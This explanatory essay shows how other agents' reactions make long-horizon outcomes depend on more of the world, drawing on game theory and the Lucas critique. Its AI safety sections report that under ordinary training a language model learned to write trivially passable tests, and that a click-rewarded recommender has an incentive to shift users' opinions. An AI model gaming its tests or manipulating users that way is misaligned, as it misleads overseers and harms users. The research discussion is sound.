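# How other agents' reactions make long-term outcomes depend on more of the world

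## What is the claim about horizons and other agents' reactions?

When someone pursues a distant result, other people have time to notice and change what they do. A shop that cuts prices to win customers over a year must consider that competitors may cut theirs, and a government that taxes a product must consider that buyers may switch to another. The best-known treatment of this in economics is the Lucas critique, which holds that people change their behavior when policy changes, so their past behavior is a poor guide to a new policy's effects. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm, face the related question of whether an AI system that pursues a distant outcome must take into account how people and institutions will respond to it.

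The argument that it must has four steps:

1. A longer horizon gives more agents time to respond to what the system does.
2. Their responses change the outcome enough to matter.
3. So the outcome depends on the behaviour of more agents.
4. So a system that pursues the outcome well must anticipate those agents.

An agent here is anything that chooses what to do by considering the consequences, such as a person, a firm, a ministry or another AI system. How long agents have to respond doesn't determine how large their response will be. For example, a thousand people may have years to respond and not care, while a single competitor may undo everything within an hour. If agents have time to respond and their responses are large enough to matter, the long-term outcome depends on more of the world. Showing that a system must anticipate those responses takes a further argument, because it might do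 well by watching and correcting as it goes, or by following a rule that works whatever the others do.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a related argument about one kind of response, human override, which it treats as a hindrance to any goal that takes time to reach. Neither argument covers goals that a system can reach almost instantly, or agents that plan over a shorter period than their goals would take. Both are also limited because the people who might intervene are many and often at odds with one another.

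### The terms, with two bakeries

A *goal* is an outcome that someone chooses actions to bring about, such as higher profit for a baker. The *horizon* is the length of time over which someone pursues or measures the outcome, such as a week or a year. *Goal dependence* is the set of people, institutions and conditions that can affect whether the baker succeeds. This week's profit depends on the oven, the weather and the passers-by. This year's profit also depends on the rival bakery across the street and the landlord, who may raise the rent if the shop is busy. An *adaptive response* is a change that another agent makes because of what the baker did or what it expects the baker to do. For example, the rival may cut its prices after seeing the baker do so. A week of rain isn't an adaptive response, because the baker's actions don't cause it.

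A *best response* is the action that serves an agent best given what the others are doing. An *equilibrium* is a situation in which every agent is making a best response to the others, so none gains by changing its action alone. Suppose a baker and a rival shop each spend $1 to bake a loaf and sell 140 − 40p + 20r loaves a day, where p is the shop's own price and r is the other shop's price. Each shop then makes the most profit by charging 2.25 + 0.25r. Both start at $4, sell 60 loaves and make $180 a day. The baker's best response to the rival's $4 is $3.25, which raises the baker's sales to 90 loaves and profit to $202.50. The rival's best response to $3.25 is about $3.06. They keep responding in turn until prices settle at the equilibrium of $3, where each shop sells 80 loaves and makes $160 a day.

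If the rival takes a week to react, the baker earns an extra $157.50 from the cut in that time. After that, the baker makes about $20 a day less than before the cut, which wipes out the gain in roughly eight days. The baker can therefore ignore the rival when judging the cut over one week, but over a year the cut is a mistake because of the rival's reaction. If the shops were ten miles apart, the 20 in the formula would be close to zero, and the rival's reaction would hardly matter over any horizon.

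### A rival and a hill

A hill does not get steeper because a cyclist has trained, but other people can react to what someone does or plans to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference by comparing kicking a rock with kicking a person. Someone who wants to kick a rock down a slope needs to know its mass, how firmly it sits and how the ground slopes, none of which depends on the kicker's plans. A person in the same spot may dodge or hit back, and will consider what the kicker would do next.

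The encyclopedia's longer example has a fugitive choosing among three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% risk from falling rocks, and one carries a 20% risk from cobras. Alone, the fugitive should take the safe bridge. But suppose an armed pursuer is on the far bank and succeeds only by waiting at the right bridge. Any fixed choice is now bad, because a pursuer who can follow the fugitive's reasoning will be waiting there, so both should randomise. If the pursuer cares only whether the fugitive dies, then in equilibrium the fugitive takes the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%, and survives about 60% of the time. Adding a pursuer who adapts makes the most dangerous bridge the one the fugitive should use most, even though the rocks and cobras are as dangerous as before.

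*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this contrast into a test. It counts a system as an agent if the system would behave differently once its actions had different effects. A firm would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. In the paper's main example, a mouse on ice looks for cheese, which is on the right nine times in ten and on the left otherwise. The mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so heading right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the odds were reversed and the mouse learned of it, it would head left. Its *decision rule*, the way it maps what it observes to what it does, would have changed.

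The mouse can adapt only if it finds out about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a *pre-policy intervention*, which agents learn of before they choose their decision rules, from a *post-policy intervention*, which they learn of too late to adjust. A price cut that the baker announces a month ahead is pre-policy for the rival, and a surprise one-afternoon sale is post-policy. A short horizon offers protection because most other people learn of the action too late to respond. The protection is imperfect because people also respond to what they expect, so the person on the slope may step aside before the kick.

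### Dependence, modelling and influence

Three claims are easy to confuse: that the outcome depends on other agents, that whoever pursues it must *model* those agents, and that whoever pursues it will try to influence them. Modeling agents means having information that predicts how they would act under different conditions. A wheat grower's income depends on thousands of buyers and rival growers, but the grower need not predict what any one of them will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point about perfectly competitive markets, where each firm can treat the others as passive features of the environment. A driver joining a motorway predicts what other drivers will do but has no wish to change their habits. A lobbyist depends on legislators, predicts what they will do and tries to influence them.

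Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, gave part of this separation a mathematical form. They drew a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows show what causes what, and proved which diagrams allow which incentives when there is a single decision to make. A variable has *value of control* if the decision-maker would gain from being able to set it. It has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy changes its decision in some case when the variable changes. An *instrumental control incentive* is possible only where a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the payoff. Hence a payoff can depend on something that the decision-maker has no means of influencing, and a good policy can respond to something without any incentive to alter it. (A response incentive is weaker than a need for a model, since a thermostat responds to temperature without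 predicting anyone.)

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns its reward from clicks. Posts shape the user's opinions, and opinions shape what the user clicks, so the system has an incentive to influence opinions. It might, for instance, promote posts that stir strong emotion because emotional users are easier to predict. They proposed instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original preferences would predict. The system would still tailor posts to the user, and real clicks would still depend on opinions, but shifting those opinions would no longer increase its reward. The diagrams used in this analysis show whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is, and drawing them requires knowing in advance which variables affect which.

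Each claim therefore needs its own support. The claim about dependence needs evidence of how large and how fast people's reactions are. A case for modelling has to explain why simpler methods, such as trial and error or a cautious fixed rule, would do worse. A case for influence has to look at what the system's objective rewards and what options it has. General arguments that AI systems will seek power do not settle the claim about influence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) found some truth in the idea that power is useful for almost any final goal. He also proved that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals, which limits what the idea predicts. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

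### Why the argument matters for AI safety

Some researchers hope to make very capable systems safe by confining them to a narrow field or a short horizon. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is mainly about planners with "strategic awareness" of what power over people would bring them, but it also considers both restrictions. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer.

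The essay *Thoughts on Human Models* takes the idea of a narrow field further by calling for more work on systems that do not model people at all. In one example, an AI designs a city's transit network. If the AI knows what people find convincing, its plan may look good without being good, and human reviewers would struggle to tell the difference. The essay also argues that a small design change could turn a system with accurate models of people into one that manipulates them. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a similar design, an AI that is extremely good with materials and technology but barred from modelling minds beyond an approved level of detail.

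Adaptive responses are a problem for this hope because they can make a goal depend on things outside its field. Suppose the task is to keep a city's traffic flowing for ten years, and the permitted subject is roads and signals. Over those ten years, drivers change their routes, families move to wherever the commute has become easier, residents sue, and a new council tears up the lanes. *Thoughts on Human Models* concedes that its own transit example is hard to specify without modelling the people who will ride. Arbital lists among the requirements a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a human, including when it models something else that humans partly affect. Over a decade, humans affect most of a city. If good performance requires anticipating people, a ban on modelling them would either fail to prevent it or make the system much less useful on such tasks.

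The opposing hope starts from the fact that much useful work ends before anyone reacts to it. A theorem does not change when someone tries to prove it. Carlsmith mentions translation and protein classification as tasks that did not seem to need planning towards goals in the world, at least at 2021 performance levels. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, discuss a coffee-fetching robot that has a reason to survive only until it finishes the errand. They worry about "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply to long timeframes, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise allows that short-sighted systems could to some degree avoid the tendency to acquire resources and preserve themselves. Longer projects may still be possible, since people can split them into short tasks and do the planning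 themselves.

MONA, a training method from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), is also built on this hope. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise its present reward plus the rewards it expects later. Under MONA, it maximises only the immediate reward for each step plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be in future. Farquhar and colleagues proved that this gives the system no incentive to control any later state or reward. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, and it scored well in training but badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training but much better on the separate tests.

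The system can still try to mislead the overseer about a single step, and it will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to understand. The overseer also has to supply the foresight, which is what matters most for the argument about horizons. A road planner trained this way would build what its reviewers expect to work in ten years, so the reviewers would have to foresee how drivers and the council would react. This seems a real gain in safety, but it also makes the plan's quality depend on how well the reviewers can predict other people.

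How far short-horizon systems can go depends partly on demand. Carlsmith expects people to want long-term work automated, including the running of factories and companies, and expects competition to increase that demand. *From AGI to ASI* says the most impactful systems are likely to be fully autonomous agents. How far short-horizon systems can go also depends on what counts as the end of a task. A spam filter classifies each message in a fraction of a second, before any sender can react, but spammers study the results and rewrite their messages for as long as the filter stays in use. If its owner cares how much spam gets through this year, the horizon is a year. A translation that someone needs once is finished when it is delivered, so the argument does not apply to it.

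## Why does a longer horizon bring more agents' reactions into an outcome?

Every other agent has a *response lag*, the time it needs to notice an action, decide what to do and act. When a courier firm cuts its prices, a rival may hear of it within days from a customer who asks for the same deal, then spend two weeks working out whether it can afford to match the cut and another week changing its price list. The firm's drivers may notice nothing until their rounds get heavier, and may then have to wait for the next pay talks. A regulator usually waits for complaints and holds an inquiry before it acts. All of these reactions come too late to affect the firm's profit after one week, but they may all affect its profit after two years.

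### The courier firm over two years

Suppose the cut earns the firm an extra 100 a week. The rival matches it after week 4, which costs the firm 60 a week from then on. The drivers win higher pay after week 26, which costs another 30 a week, and the regulator acts after week 52, which costs 40. (All the figures are invented.)

| Horizon | Who has responded | Weekly gain by then | Running total | Forecast without reactions |
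|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | nobody | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 26 weeks | rival | 40 | 1,280 | 2,600 |
| 52 weeks | rival, drivers | 10 | 1,540 | 5,200 |
| 104 weeks | rival, drivers, regulator | −30 | −20 | 10,400 |

During the first year, the cut looks better the longer the firm waits to judge it. In the second year, the firm loses 30 a week until the whole gain is gone. A forecast that ignores reactions is exactly right at four weeks but 10,420 too high at two years. The rival accounts for 6,000 of that error, partly because its response is the largest and partly because it came first.

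The same sum works for any action. Let *d* be the direct effect per week. Agent *i* has a response lag of *Lᵢ* weeks and makes a response of size *rᵢ*, and each unit of that response changes the outcome by *mᵢ* a week. Over a horizon of *H* weeks, the total effect is

*V(H) = dH + Σ rᵢmᵢ(H − Lᵢ)*, summing over the agents with *Lᵢ < H*.

For the courier firm over two years, this gives 10,400 − 6,000 − 2,340 − 2,080 = −20. In this formula, a longer horizon can add agents to the sum but never removes one. It also gives more weight to the agents already there. For example, the rival's response covers none of the first four weeks but 96% of the two years. An agent whose response doesn't affect the firm's profit has an *m* of zero and adds nothing over any horizon, however strong the response is.

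The formula treats the responses as separate, but in practice one often sets off another. The drivers might ask for more pay because the rival, having matched the cut, is hiring drivers to carry its own extra parcels. Their lag would then run from the rival's move, and without a rival there would be no pay rise. The courier firm can react too. It might restore its old price at week 52, before the regulator acts, to keep its 1,540. But if the pay rise stays, the firm loses 30 a week even when the rival's price goes straight back up, which is just what it would have lost by keeping the cut. Comparing the cut with some other price raises the same difficulty, because the other price would have drawn reactions of its own. (Policy regret, a measure from learning theory, counts those too.)

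Toulis and Parkes (2015), in *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory*, defined a similar quantity for experiments. Their effect of a new policy at time *t* is the result at that time if everyone is under the new rules, minus the result if everyone had stayed under the old ones. The long-term effect is this difference once people have finished adapting. In one of their examples, an auction raises its reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell. This might bring in more money at first, but the net effect could be a loss as bidders change their bids or move to another platform.

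A modest change in behaviour can reverse the result. In an example from Toulis and Parkes, a platform earns $10 when someone takes one action and loses $2 when they take another. If 20% of people take the profitable action, the platform earns an average of $0.40 per action. If adaptation cut that share to 10%, it would lose an average of $0.80. An ordinary experiment can miss such a change because it usually ends before people have adapted and puts only some of them under the new rules. Toulis and Parkes therefore model how behaviour evolves, though they acknowledge that the accuracy of such models is unsettled.

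### How causal games represent a reaction

The formula adds up responses but doesn't define what counts as one. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides a more exact language for this. A *causal game* is a diagram in which arrows show what causes what and some variables are decisions by agents with their own aims. The mechanised version adds, for each variable, a second variable that represents the rule producing it. The original variables, such as this week's price, the number of parcels and the profit, are called *object-level variables*. The added ones, such as the rival's way of setting prices or the relation between price and demand, are called *mechanism variables*.

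An arrow from one mechanism to an agent's decision rule means the agent may choose a different rule if that mechanism changes. The rival's reaction to the courier firm is therefore an arrow from the firm's pricing rule to the rival's pricing rule. Another arrow may run back, since the firm's best rule also depends on the rival's. Unlike arrows between object-level variables, arrows between mechanisms can form loops like this.

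Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects, and this definition provides a test for these arrows. Suppose the courier firm changes its pricing rule and the rival's rule changes too. To find out whether the rival is adapting, one would repeat the experiment in a world where the rival's price has no effect on anything and the rival knows it. An agent would then have no reason to adjust its rule, so the rule would stay the same. If the rival's price still followed the firm's, the link would be mechanical. For instance, an old contract might tie the rival's price to the firm's by a formula.

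Whether a system passes this test can depend on how much of its history one includes. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room instead of warming it. The thermostat will not adapt, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which the finished policy is frozen but the training process would have produced a different one in a different environment. This matters for horizons because people often go back and change the fixed systems they made. The rival's pricing software may not adapt this week, but over two years somebody will rewrite it.

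### One-off and lasting changes

In these diagrams, a post-policy intervention changes an object-level variable. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism, so agents can choose new rules. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market in which a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. Getting a job raises the worker's payoff by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away, but its hiring system only has data on whether the applicant went to university.

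In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm's system hires everyone, though it would reject a graduate. Suppose a lottery then sends half of all workers to university. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, its system rejects the graduates, and with these payoffs the average worker gets 1.75. If the firm does know, it can no longer infer anything about an applicant from a degree, so its best rule is to hire everyone. Hammond and colleagues calculate that the average worker then gets 4.25. The lottery's effect therefore depends heavily on whether the firm can adjust, and here the adjustment helps the workers.

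Kenton and colleagues connect the distinction to time by letting their mouse on the ice play repeatedly and learn only from earlier rounds. If someone swaps the odds of the cheese being on the left or right for a single round, the mouse can't adapt. It heads right as usual and has a 30% chance of finding the cheese instead of 70%. If the swap is permanent, the mouse does badly at first, then learns to head left and finds the cheese 70% of the time again. Suppose it needs ten rounds to learn. Someone who swaps the odds for a hundred rounds to protect the cheese would save about four pieces, rather than the forty they would predict if they assumed the mouse kept heading right.

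The link to horizons is an inference from these definitions, not a theorem in either paper. An action is post-policy for everyone who hasn't yet learned of it or can't yet change course. As time passes, more people learn of it and become free to change course. For the courier firm's rival, the price cut is post-policy in week 2 and pre-policy by week 10. A longer horizon therefore turns post-policy interventions into pre-policy ones, so long as the action or its effects last. (The action itself can be brief. A city builds a bridge once, and people then have decades to rearrange their lives around it.)

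Another example from Kenton and colleagues shows where the extra arrow comes from. A player chooses between slot machines twice. The machines' odds can't affect how the player chooses in the first round, because the player has seen nothing yet, but they can affect the second choice through the first round's winnings. If the diagram leaves out the details of the first round and merges the two rounds, it has an arrow straight from the odds to the player's decision rule. With only one round, there would be no such arrow.

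How long a horizon must be before other agents' reactions affect the outcome depends on how fast those agents react. A week can be long enough for an automated system to react but too short for a government department. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), by Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, studies a decision-maker who deploys a rule, such as a spam filter, and people who try to get a good result from it. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to write emails that get past it. If its owner retrains it every few hours and spammers adapt once a week, the spammers' results for the week depend on the retrained filter, so they have to plan for the retraining. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the slower side ends up where it would if it moved first and the other side then made its best response.

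In real cases, some agents have adjusted to a change while others have not. At week 30, for example, the courier firm's rival and drivers have adjusted to the cut, but the regulator still behaves as it did before. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extended causal games to such cases. They proved that any set of changes, each visible to some agents and hidden from others, can be arranged in stages so that each agent's view of the game matches one stage. One can then work out the result stage by stage. Before applying the next change, one fixes the decision rules of the agents who will learn nothing more.

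Results at these in-between stages can be worse than both the result before anyone reacts and the result after everyone has. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, would normally inform on each other and serve two years each. Somebody changes the rules so that both go free if both stay silent, but tells only Alice. If only one informs, the informer still goes free and the other serves five years. Staying silent and informing are now both reasonable choices for Alice. If she tosses a coin while Bob informs as before, their expected total is 4.5 years. The total would have been 4 if neither had known about the change, and 0 or 4 if both had, depending on which equilibrium they reached. So a result measured after one agent has reacted but before another has need not lie between the result with no reactions and the result with all of them.

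### When more time does not bring in more agents

Hammond and colleagues stress that pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what agents know when they decide, not in the order of events. Time matters because news usually spreads and contracts usually expire. However, some actions stay hidden, and others are too small to prompt a reaction. If a rival has a 2% chance each week of discovering a secret discount, it has an 8% chance of knowing after four weeks and an 88% chance after two years, so this kind of secrecy mostly delays the reaction. A discount on a single street may never be worth the rival's attention, however long the horizon.

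People may also notice an action and mind it a great deal without changing what they do. Mishra and colleagues raise the sentence for mutual informing from two years each to three. The prisoners now serve six years between them instead of four, but informing is still the best choice for each, so whether or when they hear of the change doesn't affect what they do. Customers of the only water company in town are in much the same position when it raises its prices.

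A strong early reaction can prevent later ones. Suppose the rival's match had cost the courier firm 100 a week instead of 60. The cut would have earned 400 in the first four weeks and nothing afterwards. With no extra parcels, the drivers would have had no heavier rounds to complain about, and the regulator would probably have had nothing to investigate. The two-year result would then have depended on the rival alone, whereas with a weaker rival it would also have depended on the drivers and the regulator. The action also matters less once others have cancelled its effect. After the mouse has learned, it finds the cheese 70% of the time, whichever side the cheese usually lies on. This is an exception to the claim that goal dependence widens with the horizon, and the formula misses it because it assumes that later responses will happen regardless of earlier ones.

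A crowd, however, may add only one thing to keep track of, even when thousands of people respond. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) asked when a group can be treated as a single agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with simple preferences of its own.

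How well this shortcut worked depended on the voting rule. When the median vote decided, its prediction error was 89% smaller than that of a forecast assuming no change. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which is designed to make people vote honestly, it was 95% smaller. But when a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, the shortcut did 9% worse than assuming no change. The simulation was a proof of concept with deliberately simple citizens, so the percentages are weak evidence about real electorates. It does show that the institution through which people act can determine whether a forecaster may ignore the individuals. Even where the shortcut works, the outcome still depends on all 1,000 citizens, but a forecaster needs to know less to predict it.

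Gains that are locked in early are safer, though often only from some agents' reactions. The courier firm could use its four-week head start to sign customers to two-year contracts. If that removed the rival's effect entirely, the two-year total would be 5,980 instead of −20. This is well short of 10,400 because the drivers could still win their pay rise and the regulator could still act.

An agent can lock in its own behaviour without locking in the result, because the result also depends on how other agents respond. In a game that Mishra and colleagues discuss, one player has an action that is better for it whatever the other player does, and earns 2 by taking it. If that player instead commits publicly to its other action beforehand, it earns 3, but only because the commitment changes the other player's best reply and the other player switches to it.

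Finally, others can react to an action before it happens if they expect it. If the courier firm's rival hears of the plan early and matches the cut on its first day, the firm earns 160 in the first four weeks instead of 400. Zrnic and colleagues describe ride-sharing drivers who anticipated a pricing algorithm's reaction. They switched off their apps together so that the algorithm would register a shortage, then came back once fares had risen. Anticipation also makes long-term effects harder to measure. Toulis and Parkes's method assumes that people don't foresee which policy they will face, and have settled on how to behave before the experiment begins. If people do foresee a policy, they may change their behaviour before the first measurement, and a comparison of before and after will miss that part of the reaction.

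## What does the Lucas critique show, and how large is the effect?

In the early 1970s, economists forecast the effects of government policy with large sets of equations fitted to past data. The main models implied that a country could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that these forecasts gave no useful information about what a new policy would do, because the equations contained people's decision rules and a new policy would change those rules.

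### The argument

The method that Lucas attacked starts from an equation of the form

*yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)*.

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is policy, *ε* is chance and *θ* is a list of numbers, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Economists estimate *θ* from past data, put in a new policy for *x* and calculate the result. This works only if *θ* stays the same when the policy changes. But *θ* reflects how much households save, when firms invest and how sellers set prices, which all depend on what people expect the government to do. Holding *θ* fixed assumes that people will keep expecting the old policy after the government has dropped it.

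Lucas proposed describing a policy as a rule with parameters *λ*, such as how much a central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises. Since people's behaviour depends on the rule, *θ* becomes *θ(λ)*. A change of policy affects the economy directly, through *x*, and also by changing people's decision rules. The usual method kept the old *θ* under the new policy, so it counted only the direct effect.

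Lucas accepted that the models forecast the next few quarters well. Forecasters refitted their equations often, and when recent errors all ran in one direction they shifted the next forecast to compensate. This kept the models close to the data while *θ* drifted, but it couldn't tell anyone where *θ* would settle under a policy that nobody had tried. (Lucas said that earlier economists had already made most of these points. Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) credits the power of the explanation for attaching Lucas's name to the idea.)

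One of Lucas's examples, a tax credit for firms that buy equipment, shows how large the error can be. Existing estimates treated any credit as permanent, but governments often use a temporary one to persuade firms to invest sooner. Suppose a machine costs $100 and, using Lucas's rates, interest is 14% a year and equipment wears out at 15% a year. Owning the machine for a year then costs $29. A permanent 10% credit cuts this only to $26.10, because it also lowers the machine's resale price.

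Now suppose firms know that the credit will apply every other year. A firm that buys in a credit year pays $90 and has a machine worth $85 a year later, when buyers must again pay full price. After interest, its cost for the year is $17.60. In a year without the credit, the cost is $37.50. Switching the credit on therefore saves the firm $19.90 instead of $2.90, and in Lucas's model the effect on investment is also about seven times as large. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas put the factor at about 4.5. The factor would probably be somewhat smaller if firms needed more than a year to adjust.

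Lucas looked for parameters that policy doesn't change, ones that describe tastes and technology rather than expectations. In one of his models, sellers see the price in their own market and have to guess why it has risen. They gain by producing more if local demand is up, but not if all prices are rising. The response of output to surprise inflation is *βτ²/(σ² + τ²)*. *β* measures how readily sellers shift production from one period to another, which depends on things like how well goods keep, and *τ²* is the variance of local prices around the general level. Lucas saw no reason for policy to change either. But *σ²*, the variance of the general price level around what people expected, rises when policy makes demand more erratic. If *τ²* is 4 and *σ²* goes from 1 to 4, the response falls from 0.8*β* to 0.5*β*, because sellers learn to attribute more of any price rise to inflation.

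### An invented Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment is 6% minus half of surprise inflation, the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expected, and that people have long expected 2% inflation. An economist studying the data will find that unemployment equals 7% minus half of inflation. This formula fits the past perfectly, and it predicts that holding inflation at 6% will keep unemployment at 4%.

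The government tries it, and each year people move their expected inflation halfway towards the actual rate. The last column of the table shows the forecasts of an economist who updates the relation every year to match the latest figures.

| Year | Expected inflation | Unemployment | Forecast from old relation | Forecast after yearly correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
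| 3 | 5% | 5.5% | 4% | 5% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 5.75% | 4% | 5.5% |
| Much later | near 6% | near 6% | 4% | near 6% |

The old relation is right in the first year and then increasingly wrong. It predicts that unemployment will be 2 points lower in each of the ten years, a total of 20. The actual total is about 4, and half of that comes in the first year. Correcting the relation every year makes its forecasts for the coming year much better. But after year 4 the corrected relation puts unemployment at 8.75 minus half of inflation, which still implies that higher inflation would reduce unemployment permanently. Lucas described a similar pattern in the inflation of the time, with fitted Phillips curves roughly forecasting its first phase but not the unfavourable shift that followed.

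The speed of the reaction depends on how people learn of the policy. If the government announces the 6% target and everyone believes it, expected inflation rises at once and unemployment never falls. The habit of closing half the gap can also change. Suppose the government raised inflation by a point every year. People who kept to this habit would end up underestimating inflation by 2 points each year, and unemployment would stay at 5%. Eventually they would presumably notice that they were always wrong in the same direction, and change the habit. So a forecaster who allows for learning but treats the way people learn as fixed still makes the mistake Lucas described.

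### What the tests found

In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed how it ran monetary policy, and over the following years it responded much more strongly to inflation. If Lucas's effect is large, relations fitted to earlier data should have broken down. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, looked for such a break in quarterly US data from 1966 to 1997. They compared a backward-looking model, in which inflation and output depend on their own past values and past interest rates, with forward-looking models, in which people act on forecasts of the future. Economists had developed forward-looking models largely in answer to Lucas, so these should have been the more stable models.

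Estrella and Fuhrer found close to the opposite. For each model, they measured how much the fit improved when the coefficients could differ before and after 1979. For the backward-looking model, chance alone would produce an improvement that large 19% to 66% of the time, depending on the periods compared. For the simpler forward-looking model, the probability was far below one in a million. A version of that model with more persistent shocks did better but still failed, with probabilities of 5% or less.

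There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The forward-looking models already fitted the data badly, and the simpler one failed only because the average levels of inflation and output had shifted. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely break date instead of fixing it in advance, the backward-looking model looked unstable too, with a break around 1983. They concluded that the effect Lucas described did not seem very large in practice, and that building expectations into a model did not guarantee stability.

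A relation can pass such a test because it is stable or because the test is too weak to detect a change. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) examined this using simulated economies in which the Lucas critique held by construction. People looked ahead, knew the central bank's rule and noticed at once when it changed. Each simulated history had 120 quarters under one rule and 120 under another, with rules based on published estimates of the Federal Reserve's behaviour before and after about 1980. Rudebusch fitted a backward-looking model to 5,000 histories for each combination and applied the Chow test, a standard check for a change in coefficients.

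The test typically detected a policy change 6% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate of about 5%, and its highest detection rate was 16%. The coefficients also moved little. The sum of the coefficients on past inflation, which measures how long inflation persists, ranged only from 0.72 to 0.90 across the six rules. The effect was larger in economies where output responded more strongly to interest rates. Roughly doubling that response raised the highest detection rate to 45%. Rudebusch also warned that a backward-looking model might not suit policy rules unlike any used in the past.

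Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argued that the usual tests lack the power to detect the effect. A new policy changes both the coefficients of a fitted relation and the size of the random errors around it. The Chow test assumes that the errors are equally large before and after, so noisy data from the earlier period can hide a real shift. Lubik and Surico also simulated a bigger change of policy than Rudebusch had. His method required a central bank that always raised interest rates by more than any rise in inflation, so he adjusted some of the estimated rules upwards. They let the early central bank raise rates by only 0.4 points for each point of inflation, and the later one by 1.5.

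The table shows how often each test detected the change in their simulations, with a 5% rate of false alarms.

| Response to a point of inflation | Fitted relation | Chow test | Test allowing for unequal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.4 to 1.5 | Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| From 0.4 to 1.5 | Output | 3% | 17% |
| From 1.5 to 2.5 | Inflation | 10% | 23% |
| From 1.5 to 2.5 | Output | 6% | 16% |

In samples about as long as the real ones, with 150 quarters on each side of the bigger change, the better test detected 78% of the shifts in the inflation relation but only 12% of those in the output relation. In actual US data from 1960 to 2005, Lubik and Surico found no break in either relation with the Chow test. Their corrected test detected breaks in both, which they dated to 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output, soon after a break in the central bank's own behaviour in 1980. The timing fits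 Lucas's argument, though other changes in the economy could also have shifted the relations.

Earlier tests' failure to find a break is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Rudebusch's coefficients are better evidence of a small effect, because their size doesn't depend on the power of a test, but they come from fairly moderate changes in the policy rule. For the bigger change that Lubik and Surico studied, a similar measure of inflation's persistence fell from 0.69 to 0.29. The effect seems to be small when a central bank moves between two rules that both keep inflation under control, and large when one of them doesn't. It can also be large when people respond to a policy's timing, as with the tax credit.

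### Changes too modest to notice

Some policy changes may be too small to alter anyone's behaviour, as Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued in 2003. Lubik and Surico use Leeper and Zha's term "modest" for changes that have no effect on people's behaviour that an economist can detect. The old relations should still forecast the effects of a modest change.

In the invented example, suppose inflation has varied around 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point, independently from year to year. A single year at 2.5% would not stand out, so people keep expecting 2%, and the old relation correctly forecasts unemployment of 5.75%. A year at 6% is four standard deviations above the average, and people would suspect a new policy straight away. If the government instead raised average inflation to 2.5% and kept it there, it would take about sixteen years for the new average to be two standard errors above the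 old one, which is roughly the point at which people who track inflation would stop attributing the difference to chance. A half-point rise can therefore be modest if it lasts one year but not if it lasts twenty, and an announcement could make people notice it on the first day.

### Forecasting a new policy with fewer assumptions

In the lecture slides *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*, Wolf introduces two ways to estimate how the US economy would have developed if the Federal Reserve had followed a simple interest-rate rule after 2021. One is to build a complete model of the economy and change the policy inside it, in which case the answer is only as good as the model. The other is to measure how people have reacted to past surprises in policy and combine those reactions.

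Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed a version of the second approach in 1995. They simulated a new rule by adding a surprise in every period that moved interest rates to where the rule would have put them. But people in such a simulation never expect the new rule, so the calculation leaves out whatever they would have done in anticipation. Leeper and Zha answered that one can credibly ignore this if the surprises are small enough, according to McKay and Wolf (2023) in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*

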